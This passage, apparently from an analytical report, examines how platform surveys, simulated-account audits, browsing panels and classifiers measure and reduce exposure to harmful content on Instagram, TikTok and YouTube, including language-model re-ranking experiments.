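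Each person answered questions about five of the 22 issues, which the software picked at random. For each issue they could answer "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "no". Anyone who had experienced at least one of the five in the past week then got follow-up questions about one of them, such as where on Instagram it had happened and how often.

Overall, 51.6% reported at least one issue in the past seven days. By age, the figures were:

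| Age | At least one of five issues in the past 7 days |
|---|---|
| 13–15 | 54.1% |
| 16–17 | 57.3% |
| 18–21 | 55.7% |
| 45 and over | 31.2% |

The age question came last, so Instagram knew the age of only the 67.5% who finished the survey. The figures by age could be off if people who'd had bad experiences that week were more or less likely to finish. Still, the gap between teenagers and people over 45 is large, and the oldest group had the lowest rate for 21 of the 22 issues.

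The 51.6% figure is the share of people who reported at least one of five issues, so the share who reported at least one of all 22 must be higher. That share would be about 96% if the issues were independent, but it is likely to be well below that because they are surely related. Somebody who sees bullying, for example, is probably more likely to see hate as well. The 51.6% also includes people whose only complaint was a frozen app or too many advertisements, so it can't serve as a rate of exposure to harmful content.

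The individual questions are more useful for that. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. More boys than girls of that age had been bullied (14.4% against 8.6%). Some of these experiences have little to do with recommendations. For example, 68.6% of people who had received unwanted sexual advances said it happened in private messages. People saw posts about self-harm all over the app, and 31.9% of those who had seen them said it was in the feed or Stories (posts that vanish after a day).

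To measure the effect of changes its well-being teams had made that half-year, Instagram also surveyed a holdout group of users it had kept on an older version of the app without those changes. Compared with this group, users of the current version were less likely to report seeing violent or disturbing images that bothered them and had less trouble posting, but they worried more about how Instagram used their data. The samples were large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point.

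### How far to trust what people report

Meta objects to the use of such surveys as evidence about what is on Instagram. *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (Rozen) describes a 2021 survey, apparently the same one, in which 19% of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had seen unwanted nudity and about 8% said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". A Meta spokesperson said the nudity figure came from asking users about their experiences, not from reviewing posts.

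The objection is partly right. People forget things, and they may remember something from three weeks ago as having happened last week. They also interpret questions differently. The bullying question asked whether anyone had "insulted or disrespected" them, which includes a lot of behavior that no rule forbids. The 8% is therefore not an exact count of teenagers who saw self-harm.

But the same survey weaknesses affect the holdout group, which answered the same questions. If a tenth of people misremember when something happened, they will do so in both groups, so the difference between the groups is still informative. Platforms also have to ask users to find out which items were unwanted. Sampling posts doesn't help much with private messages, where most sexually explicit images are sent, according to Mosseri. He said that a lot of people don't want Meta reading their messages.

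The two methods can also agree when they seem to conflict, because a tiny share of views can reach a large share of users. Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022) puts bullying and harassment at 0.04–0.05% of views on Instagram. In the survey a year earlier, 31.1% of users aged 22 to 26 said they had witnessed bullying there in the past week. At a rate of 0.045%, somebody who sees 2,100 posts a week would see about one such post, and if the posts were spread evenly, 61% of such users would see at least one. The survey figure is about half that, even though the question also covered comments and messages.

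Companies seldom publish their surveys. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares what YouTube told the EU about its risks with internal documents that came out in US lawsuits. In a 2019 strategy document, YouTube recorded that 13% of 13- to 24-year-olds regretted some of their use of the site and 30% said it had cut into their sleep. YouTube's 2025 risk assessment for the EU includes the violative view rate but no figures of this kind. Such figures would matter to a regulator because videos that break no rules can still keep teenagers up late.

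### Who gets the exposure

In the earlier example, where each user sees 2,100 posts a week, if all the violent posts went to a tenth of the users, those users would see about 30 each and the rest would see none. Prevalence would still be 0.145%, the same as when 95% of users saw at least one.

Even if every feed had the same mix of posts, exposure would vary because some people spend far more time in the app. An internal document that the Knight-Georgetown Institute cites shows that, on a given day, one in a thousand Instagram users spends more than 6.83 hours in the app. At 300 posts an hour, that is about 2,050 posts. If 0.145% of them are violent, such a user would see about three violent posts in a day, as many as the user in the earlier example sees in a week.

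Dobi and colleagues suggest measuring "user reach", the share of a day's users who saw at least one violating post, alongside prevalence. They leave the details to future work. User reach is harder to measure because a company has to label all 300 posts a person saw to learn whether any of them was violating, so a sample of 1,000 people could need up to 300,000 labels. Language models have made that affordable, since Pinterest's system already labels over a million items a day. Labeling mistakes would be a bigger obstacle. If the model wrongly flags one acceptable post in a thousand, about 26% of people who saw 300 acceptable posts and no violating ones would count as exposed. Human reviewers could remove most of these false alarms at a modest cost by checking just the flagged posts.

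Reach would still be the same whether a person saw one violent post or fifty. To find out whether the people most at risk see the most harmful content, a company has to connect what individuals see with how they feel. Meta did this with 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year. According to Reuters' *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, its researchers asked the teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then manually sampled what each had seen over three months.

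The researchers looked for what they called "eating disorder adjacent" content, such as posts with prominent displays of certain body parts, judgements of body types or disordered eating. Instagram allows such posts but bans openly promoting eating disorders. These posts made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, and 3.3% of what the others saw. The average was 4.7% if all the teenagers saw the same number of posts, and reporting only that average would have hidden the threefold difference between the groups. The pattern was similar for posts about mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, which made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

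The study doesn't establish that the posts made anybody feel worse, and Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the causal direction. A girl who already dislikes her body may search for diet videos and linger on them, and the ranker then shows her more. The posts may also come first and the unhappiness follow, or something else, such as a friend's illness or a competitive sport, may lead to both. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed the study for Reuters, considered the methodology robust and said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The results fit that account, but they would look much the same if the teenagers had mostly sought the posts out. An experiment that reduced such posts for a random half of a similar group, and asked both halves the same questions a few months later, would help to settle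 whether the posts do harm.

Meta's usual measurements would have missed nearly all of this content. The company's existing screening tools failed to detect 98.5% of the sensitive content that it thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Its researchers weren't surprised, because the tools were built to find rule violations and work on a new detector had only recently begun. Prevalence also excludes these posts because Meta's rules permit them.

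Meta told Reuters that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers see on Instagram. If it also halved the posts in this study for every teenager, those posts would still make up about 5% of what teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, a larger share than other teenagers saw before the cut.

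## How outsiders measure exposure: simulated accounts and browsing records

Meta's researchers could look up three months of what each teenager had seen, but researchers outside the company can't, and the data available to them has shrunk. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Meta has since agreed, subject to court approval, to new protections for American teenagers, such as default time limits. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether these protections work.

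Outsiders have two main substitutes for a company's logs. They can open their own accounts and record what the platform recommends, or they can ask real people for permission to record their browsing.

### How to build a simulated-account audit

A simulated-account audit starts with fresh accounts, because an old account's history would affect its recommendations. Each account follows a script, called a persona, that sets its stated age, what it searches for and how long it watches each kind of video. A logging rule defines which recommendations count, such as the first 40 videos each day. People or a language model then label the logged videos.

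The audit also needs a comparison group of accounts that differs in one respect, such as stated age. Without one, an auditor who finds that 10% of a feed is harmful can't tell whether the persona's behaviour caused this or whether everybody gets 10%. Each persona should have several accounts, because accounts that behave identically still get somewhat different recommendations.

### Searching for help on TikTok

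In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) tested whether TikTok distinguishes users who express distress from users who look for help. They ran 30 new accounts from 1 to 7 January 2026, each with its own device identity and a US internet address. On the first day, half the accounts searched for "I feel depressed and lonely" and "why do I feel so lonely and empty?" The other half searched for "depression help" and "mental health advice". Each account watched seven videos from each search, then did no more searches and scrolled through 40 videos a day in the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommendations.

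The accounts also differed in how they watched. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each video as about mental health or not within about seven seconds. Engaged accounts then watched mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest, while avoidant accounts did the reverse. Passive accounts watched everything for six to eight seconds. Combining the two kinds of search with the three ways of watching gave six personas, with five accounts each. None of the accounts liked or followed anything.

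| Way of watching | Share of the feed about mental health |
|---|---|
| Engaged | about 45% |
| Passive | 16–20% |
| Avoidant | 11–13% |

The wording of the searches made little difference to these totals. All the personas began at similar levels. The share for the engaged accounts then climbed for several days, while the share for the others dropped sharply on the second day and stayed low.

However, the wording did change the mix. Engaged accounts that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, and the reverse was true for those that had expressed distress. Jamie and colleagues still conclude that TikTok treats the two searches as broadly equivalent, in that both lead to a similar amount of mental health content and neither keeps out harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm. "Equivalent" seems too strong, since two searches on the first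 day were enough to shift the mix towards supportive videos. The finding that asking for help doesn't keep harmful videos away is better supported.

The harmful category was broad. Its largest parts were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", and suicide and self-harm made up a somewhat smaller part. The labels were also rough. When a human annotator checked 100 videos, the model's F1 score for harmful ones was about 65%. F1 combines the share of flagged videos that are harmful with the share of harmful videos that the model flags. If those two shares were equal, about a third of the flagged videos would be harmless and the model would miss about a third of the harmful ones. These errors matter less for comparisons between personas than for the rates themselves, because all the videos were labelled the same way.

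Every account in the study searched for something related to mental health, so there is no baseline for how much mental health content a feed would contain without those searches. Jamie and colleagues attribute the 11–20% that remained in the avoidant and passive feeds to the first day's searches. But their definition of mental health content includes coping strategies and psychological well-being, which many ordinary feeds may also contain, especially in the first week of January. Adding five new accounts that searched only for an unrelated topic, such as football, could have tested this. If those accounts also got 12%, the avoidant accounts' searches would have had no lasting effect.

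### Thirteen-year-olds and eighteen-year-olds

In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026) created 20 accounts on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, half with a stated age of 13 and half with a stated age of 18. Some accounts only scrolled, watching 300 videos for about 20 seconds each. Others also scrolled through 300 videos, but searched for ordinary words such as "football" after the first 100 and for riskier words such as "fasting" and "unalive" after the next 100. There were two accounts for each combination of platform, age and behaviour.

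Researchers labelled the videos by hand. When the first labeller called a video harmful, a second checked it, and a third or fourth settled disagreements.

| Platform and behaviour | Harmful, age 13 | Harmful, age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, scrolling only | 15.00% | 8.17% |
| Instagram, scrolling only | 14.17% | 8.17% |
| TikTok, scrolling only | 7.83% | 5.67% |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.83% | 4.67% |
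| YouTube, with searches | 8.00% | 8.33% |

The first row compares 90 harmful videos out of 600 with 49 out of 600. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap if every video were an independent draw, but the videos in one feed depend on each other. The comparison is therefore effectively between two child accounts and two other accounts. If age made no difference, both child accounts would still show more harmful videos than either of the others one time in six.

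The search accounts offer a partial check because they also began by scrolling through 100 videos without searching. In that first round, 7% of the videos shown to the YouTube accounts were harmful at both ages. Either the harmful videos mostly came later in the scrolling-only runs, or one pair of 13-year-old accounts happened to get a much worse feed than the other. The younger accounts saw more harmful content in four of the five comparisons, so age may well matter, but the 15% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much.

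Nearly all of the YouTube gap also comes from videos the researchers rated low in severity. In the scrolling-only runs, they rated three of the 13-year-olds' videos as medium and none as high, compared with one medium and two high for the 18-year-olds. Their low-severity examples include a comedian's jokes about political revolutions and a parody of a controversial podcaster. Eltaher and colleagues point out that a child may find such material more distressing than an adult labeller does. That is a fair reason to count it, but a parent who reads that 15% of videos were harmful will probably imagine something worse than these examples.

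Two other choices affect the figure. The researchers picked YouTube's least restrictive parental settings, to imitate a child whose parents pay little attention. Each researcher also managed a separate set of accounts, so some of the difference between accounts may come from differences in how the researchers labelled content.

They also report that the 13-year-old YouTube accounts encountered their first harmful video after an average of 3 minutes and 6 seconds. Such figures add little information beyond the overall rate of harmful videos, because at 20 seconds a video, someone whose feed is 8% harmful will see a first harmful video after about four minutes on average.

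### What real people watched

An audit that uses scripted personas can't measure how many people behave as the scripts do. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. Participants answered a survey and installed a browser extension that saved a copy of each YouTube page they opened, so the researchers could compare the recommendations on the page with the video the person watched next. They used experts' lists to identify 290 extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists, and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The alternative list is broad, and Joe Rogan's channel accounted for over a fifth of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

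Six percent of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 15% watched one from an alternative channel. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of those channels. About half of the views came from links outside YouTube.

Many participants had answered questions about their attitudes in 2018, two years before the recording. The hostility towards women in their answers predicted what they later watched. In the researchers' model, a typical person with the lowest hostility score spends 0.08 minutes a week on extremist channels, compared with 51 minutes for a typical person with the highest.

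Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit holes", which they defined by adding one condition at a time:

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme type of channel than the current one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
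| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

For extremist channels alone, the last row falls to 1.0% of participants, or about 12 people. Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* puts YouTube's regular American users at about 247 million, and 1% of them would be roughly 2.5 million people in less than six months.

The panel study also excludes phones, because the extension worked only in Chrome and Firefox. Like the follows in the X experiment, a subscription in 2020 could have resulted from an earlier recommendation, perhaps one made before YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend less borderline content.

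### Counterfactual bots

To find the recommender's own contribution, a researcher needs to know what the same person would have watched by following it blindly. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, estimated this by combining real histories with simulated accounts. Their method has four steps:

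1. Take 120 consecutive videos from a real person's YouTube history.
2. Have four logged-in bots watch the first 60 in the same order, so that YouTube has the same information about each bot.
3. Let one bot, the control, watch the person's other 60 videos. The other three stop imitating the person and follow simple rules for 60 videos. One always takes the top "up next" video, one picks at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
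4. Give each video a partisanship score based on its channel, and subtract a rule-following bot's average from the control's.

In the paper's notation, preference = experience − algorithm. If the control averages 0.20, where higher scores are further right, and the "up next" bot averages 0.12, the person's own choices account for the extra 0.08. If the bot had averaged 0.25 instead, the recommender would have pushed further right than the person wanted to go.

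The histories came from a panel that tracked the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans. Only about 1% of the histories belonged to heavy viewers of far-right channels, so the researchers oversampled this group, using 93 of its histories and 32 from centrists. All four bots watched similar material for centrists' histories, but for those of heavy far-right viewers, the rule-following bots ended up with clearly more moderate videos than the person had chosen. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened this gap in partisanship scores by 0.002 to 0.003, so forty of them would add about 0.1, more than one standard deviation of the scores (0.08).

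Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked like any centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage further but made no difference to the sidebar.

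These results apply to YouTube on desktop computers after its 2019 changes, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The subtraction also doesn't show whether a user would have watched something else if YouTube hadn't recommended an extremist video. If a sidebar lists 19 cooking videos and one extremist video, a bot that picks at random will choose the extremist one 5% of the time. A user who picks it every time will watch only extremist videos, all of them recommended by YouTube. The method will attribute the difference to her preferences, which is correct only in the sense that she chose the videos.

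### Why the results conflict

Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, found that six of seven studies on extremist content implicated YouTube's recommender in leading people to it. Chen et al. and Hosseinmardi et al. attribute exposure mostly to user demand. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an audit can show that recommendations lead to extremist content while a panel's browsing records show that few people follow them. Counting studies this way also hides the size of the effect. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023) reports that recommendations became more extreme as simulated accounts followed them, but for accounts on the far right, the average rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1.

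Personas often behave as no person would. Jamie and colleagues' engaged accounts watched every mental health video they recognised for half a minute, for a week, without getting bored or closing the app. The choice of topic matters too. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, trained 32 accounts on one side of a contested topic and then ran them for up to an hour a day over 15 days. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked any video that matched their views, and also any cooking video. With eight accounts per topic, the feeds contained:

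| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

An auditor who tested only climate change might have found no problem with TikTok, while one who tested only politics might have reported that the topic takes over people's feeds. The cooking results are harder to interpret, because accounts that like every recipe give the ranker a good reason to send more. But the politics accounts also liked every video on their topic, and politics made up about 60–80% of their feeds.

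Platforms also change. Many of the alarming claims about YouTube date from before 2019, and nobody outside the company can rerun the old system. On TikTok, Pecher and colleagues found that accounts interested in both sides of US politics got more left-leaning videos in January 2026, whereas some audits around the 2024 election had found that the platform favoured the right. TikTok may have changed its ranking, or the news may have changed. Eltaher and colleagues cite research by Mosnar and others that found TikTok audits are often hard to reproduce and quickly go out of date.

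Results also depend on how researchers label videos. In a 2024 audit described by Eltaher and colleagues, Baker, Ging and Andreasen judged 61.5% of the YouTube Shorts videos in their study to be problematic. They were studying what boys and young men see, and their categories covered anti-feminist, racist and anti-LGBTQ messages. The gap between 61.5% and 15% reflects different personas and definitions, so we can't tell from it whether YouTube improved.

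Advocacy groups add a further bias, because failures are more useful to a campaign than uneventful results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported in 2022 that TikTok showed simulated teenagers suicide-related content within 2.6 minutes, and content about mental health and body image every 39 seconds, a category that could include a therapist's advice. Audits like this are good evidence that something can happen, because one account is enough to prove it, but weak evidence of how often it does. Williams, Farthing and McIntosh looked for weight-loss videos and COVID-19 misinformation in 600 TikTok recommendations in 2021 and found none.

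### Pooling 151 audits

*8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are ‘bad’, but…* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) combines 151 audits from 33 studies to estimate the share of recommendations that are "bad", meaning potentially harmful. The mean across audits was 10.1%, or 8.9% without three extreme results. The median was lower, at 5.9%, because a few audits with very high rates pull the mean up. The highest rate was 94.9%, from an early study of YouTube Kids that started from videos unsuitable for children. "Good" recommendations averaged 24% in the smaller set of audits that also counted them.

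The 8–10% figure is an average that counts each audit equally, however few people behave like the audit's personas. Also, 50 of the 151 audits started from bad content, some of them by searching for phrases like "flat earth" or "vaccines and autism". The figure therefore doesn't show how much of what people see is bad. These differences help explain why it is about 70 times Meta's 0.145% prevalence for violent and graphic posts on Instagram, which is based on real users' views and covers only one kind of rule violation.

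Hilbert and colleagues found no significant difference between platforms and treat recommenders as a single product with a consistent level of risk. I find that inference less convincing than their average, because over half the audits were of YouTube and the samples for other platforms were small enough to hide real differences. Another of their results depends on a single study. Bad starting points led to bad recommendations 10.5% of the time and good ones only 3.3%, but this comparison excludes four audits of children's channels. Including them raises the figure for good starting points to 9.5%, and the difference is no longer significant.

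### What Article 40 has provided so far

Better data would settle some of these disputes. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get it from very large platforms, which now number about 25. Paragraph 12 covers public data, which researchers request directly from the platform. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, such as personalised recommendation histories, an example listed by the Weizenbaum Institute. With these, a researcher could compare what thousands of real 13- and 18-year-olds saw, on phones as well as computers.

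For the second route, a national regulator must vet the researcher. Applicants must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). They must also first consider whether public data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

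The process opened in October 2025 and has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026, all still under assessment. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access, though the process was improving. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one team describes applying for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. Almost four months later, it learned that it had failed on five of seven counts, including proof of independence from commercial interests. Two of its members had taken part in an earlier pilot on how the procedure should work.

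Public data has been only slightly easier to get. The Weizenbaum Institute reports inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year. The Commission has since opened several proceedings over public data, accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress and fined X. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, September 2026) summarises a keynote in which the social scientist Katrin Weller described Article 40 as helpful but not a perfect solution.

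Simulated accounts usually break a platform's terms of service, but Pecher and colleagues argue that paragraph 12 of the law also permits their use in research on systemic risks.

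## Filtering and demoting items that classifiers judge harmful

Companies usually find individual harmful items with a classifier, a model that takes a post's text, images or sound and scores from 0 to 1 how likely the post is to be harmful. Engineers train it on posts that people or other models have labelled.

The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold and decides what happens to items above it. A video platform might remove videos that score above 0.98, stop recommending those above 0.8 and downrank those above 0.5. A video that scores between 0.8 and 0.98 stays on the site, where subscribers and people who search for it can still watch it.

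One way to downrank a video is to multiply the ranker's score by one minus the harm score. A video with a ranker score of 0.5 and a harm score of 0.6 drops to 0.2, which puts it below a harmless video with 0.3. This method is weakest against the most engaging harmful videos, because they start with high ranker scores. If the ranker had given the same harmful video 0.9, it would drop only to 0.36 and still rank above the harmless one.

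Removing an item needs stronger evidence than downranking it, so the thresholds differ, because a wrongful removal does more harm. If a platform wrongly downranks a cookery channel's video, the channel loses some of the video's views, but it loses all of them if the platform wrongly removes the video.

A classifier can score a video within moments of its upload, but moderation decisions often come much later. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 70% of moderation decisions on YouTube and Pinterest came over 30 days after the item appeared, by which time it had probably already received many of its views.

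### Why most flags can be wrong

On a test set in which half the videos were harmful, the classifier built by Li and colleagues was right 93.9% of the time. Harmful videos are much rarer in most feeds, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose a classifier is right 94% of the time on both harmful and harmless items, and it checks 100,000 of them:

| Harmful share | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
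|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,000 | 3,000 | 94% |
| 5% | 4,700 | 5,700 | 45% |
| 0.2% | 188 | 5,988 | 3% |

Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, falls as harmful items become rarer, because the classifier wrongly flags 6% of the harmless ones. If 0.2% of items are harmful, close to the rates Meta and YouTube publish for rule violations, automatic removal would take down about 32 harmless items for each harmful one.

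Raising the threshold increases precision but leaves more harmful items up. Suppose there are 200 harmful items and about 100,000 harmless ones. If a stricter setting catches 60% of the harmful items and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones, it flags 120 harmful items and about 10 harmless ones. Precision is then 92%, but 80 harmful items stay up.

Having reviewers check everything the classifier flagged also helps. If the reviewers are also right 94% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the classifier's, precision rises from 3% to 33%. But reviewers often make the same mistakes as the classifier. For example, both may mistake a joke about suicide for harmful content.

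### Meta's removals and its language models

Meta has published the precision of its enforcement since late 2025. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company relabels a sample of the content it has acted on and calculates the share that broke the rules. Two people may label an item, with a third to settle disagreements. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. At the end of June 2026, Meta put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

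These figures describe the output of the whole process, including human review, so they don't contradict the 3% above. Many mistakes still remain. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports at least 36.5 million wrongly flagged items on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta also presented the errors as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That is consistent with about one removal in ten being a mistake, which matters more to someone whose post was removed.

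Precision doesn't measure how much harmful content a classifier misses. The strict classifier in the example above has a precision of 92% but misses 40% of the harmful items. A company can therefore reduce its mistaken removals by removing less. Meta said in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce them. Engadget reported that over the first months of that effort, removals fell and violent content and bullying rose on Facebook.

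A better classifier can catch more harmful content while making fewer mistakes, and Meta expects language models to do this. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes an early test in which a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also expects the new models to cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

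The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell by almost 30% between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models. Meta also moved to AI tools for measuring prevalence at about the same time, and this could also have lowered the figure. If the measurement tools miss the same kinds of image as the removal tools, the prevalence figure will leave out images that should have been removed.

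However, Meta reported no similar fall on Instagram, and a change in measurement would probably have affected both apps. Its explanation is therefore plausible.

### YouTube's borderline videos

A platform can stop promoting a video that doesn't break its rules. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, such as those claiming that the earth is flat. The videos stayed on the site, and YouTube could still recommend them to channel subscribers.

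In February 2021 a YouTube spokesman responded to a study by the Anti-Defamation League, an American civil rights group, which had found that YouTube was much more likely to recommend extremist videos to people who had already watched some. He said that views of this type of content from recommendations had dropped by more than 70% in the US. The Mozilla Foundation's *Congratulations YouTube Now Show Your Work* lists this reply among YouTube's "excuses" and asks for the evidence.

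Two studies by outside researchers are consistent with the demotion having worked. In the browsing records that Chen and colleagues collected in 2020, people rarely followed recommendations to extremist channels they didn't subscribe to. Bots run by Hosseinmardi and colleagues ended up with videos that were more moderate than those heavy far-right viewers chose for themselves. But neither study measured the system before 2019, so neither can confirm the 70% drop or show that the demotion caused it.

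Even if the figure is right, total viewing of borderline videos may have fallen much less. If recommendations supplied 30 of every 100 views, and subscriptions, searches and outside links supplied the rest, cutting views from recommendations by 70% would remove 21 of the 100. Demotion also does little to reduce viewing by people who have already subscribed, who accounted for most views of extremist channels in Chen and colleagues' panel.

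### Asking a language model which of two videos is worse

A classifier needs many labelled examples, and it may miss a dangerous challenge that became popular last week. Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, tried a method that needs few or no labels. They gave a language model the text of two videos, asked which was more harmful, and let it answer "A", "B" or "NONE".

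The software asks the model which video is more harmful in every pair from a list, in both orders. Each time the model picks a video, that video gets a point. If the model answers "NONE", neither video gets a point, so harmless videos aren't penalised when compared with each other. The software then sorts the list from fewest points to most. This method needs no threshold, and a mistake moves a harmless video down the list without removing it.

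Oak and colleagues tried three prompts. The simplest did not define "harmful", another defined it using Jo and colleagues' six categories, and the last gave examples of harmful videos. The researchers chose these examples by grouping harmful videos by similarity and taking the most typical one from each group.

They tested the method with GPT-3.5 Turbo on lists of 20 videos drawn at random from the *MetaHarm* collection, with 100 lists for each share of harmful videos from 10% to 50%. For comparison, they also sorted the lists by scores from two moderation tools: Perspective, which rates the toxicity of comments, and OpenAI's Moderation API.

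One measure, exponentially weighted normalization (EWN), gives the first place in a list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. It adds up the weights of the places that hold harmless videos, then rescales the total so that the worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1. In a list of four videos with one harmful video in second place, the weights of the harmless videos add up to 0.6875. The total would be 0.4375 if the harmful video came first, which is the worst order, and 0.875 if it came last, which is the best. The score is therefore (0.6875 − 0.4375) / (0.875 − 0.4375), or about 0.57.

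These are the results for lists with six harmful videos out of 20:

| How the list was sorted | Harmful videos in the top five | Average position of the first harmful video | EWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 1.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 |
| Perspective | 1.3 | 3.5 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.1 | 4.1 | 0.76 |
| Language model, no definition | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.84 |
| Language model, definition | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.85 |
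| Language model, examples | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.86 |
| Perfect order | 0 | 15 | 1.00 |

The first column of numbers in the table interprets the underlying measure differently from how Oak and colleagues describe it. They describe it as the share of the top five videos that are harmless, and report that it rose from 70.5% to 90.5% when 10% of the videos were harmful. But in unsorted lists, it stays near 75% whether 10% or 50% of the videos are harmful, which is impossible under that description. They almost certainly counted the share of harmful videos that fall outside the top five, which would be 75% by chance in a list of 20.

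GPT-3.5 Turbo halves the number of harmful videos near the top, but a viewer still meets the first one at about the fifth video instead of the fifteenth. The model is several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. Results in these tests depended heavily on the model. Mistral-7B, small enough to run on one machine, reached 0.82 with examples, while two of the three prompts made Llama2-13B's order worse than no sorting.

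The comparison with the moderation tools favours the language model, because harm in this collection includes clickbait and videos of online games, which neither tool was built to detect. On a set of hate speech, all the methods scored above 0.99. On a set of toxic comments, both moderation tools scored about 0.99, and the language model scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Oak and colleagues suspect that Perspective's training data included those comments. The language model's advantage seems to be mainly that it can recognise a wider range of harms, which is still useful because a platform can change the definition of harm by editing a prompt.

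The number of questions is a harder problem. A list of 20 items has 190 pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders takes 380 questions. For the 100 items that Instagram's heavy ranker orders, each request would take 9,900. A platform could instead score each video once and reuse the score for all viewers, but it would then no longer compare videos directly. Oak and colleagues also suggest using the method to promote content, such as posts that encourage civic participation.

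### Eighteen thousand simulated viewers

A filter that changes what people watch may also change what the platform later recommends to them. Li and colleagues tested this on YouTube with filters that run in the viewer's browser and don't require the company's cooperation.

They created 18 conditions with 1,000 simulated viewers in each. Viewers used either the homepage or Up-Next, the queue of videos beside the one that is playing. They began by watching about 100 videos for 30 seconds each, of which 0%, 25% or 50% were harmful. After that they had no filter or one of two kinds:

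- Downranking sorted all the recommendations by harm score, from lowest to highest.
- Replacement swapped every video that scored above 0.8 for a random harmless one.

Each viewer then went through 30 rounds. In each round, YouTube produced recommendations, the classifier scored their titles and descriptions, the filter changed the list, and the viewer picked one video to watch. Each video was 0.9 times as likely to be picked as the one above it. In a list of 20, the top video would have an 11% chance of being picked and the last a 1.5% chance.

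The researchers measured the harmful share in YouTube's original recommendations, before the filter changed them. After 30 rounds it was 4.16% with a filter and 4.70% without. Separating the conditions gives a clearer picture:

| Page | No filter | Replacement | Downranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 8.48% | 8.13% | 7.00% |
| Up-Next | 0.93% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| Both | 4.70% | 4.49% | 3.82% |

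Downranking worked better than no filter on both pages. Replacement had a small effect on the homepage, but its overall difference from no filter could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

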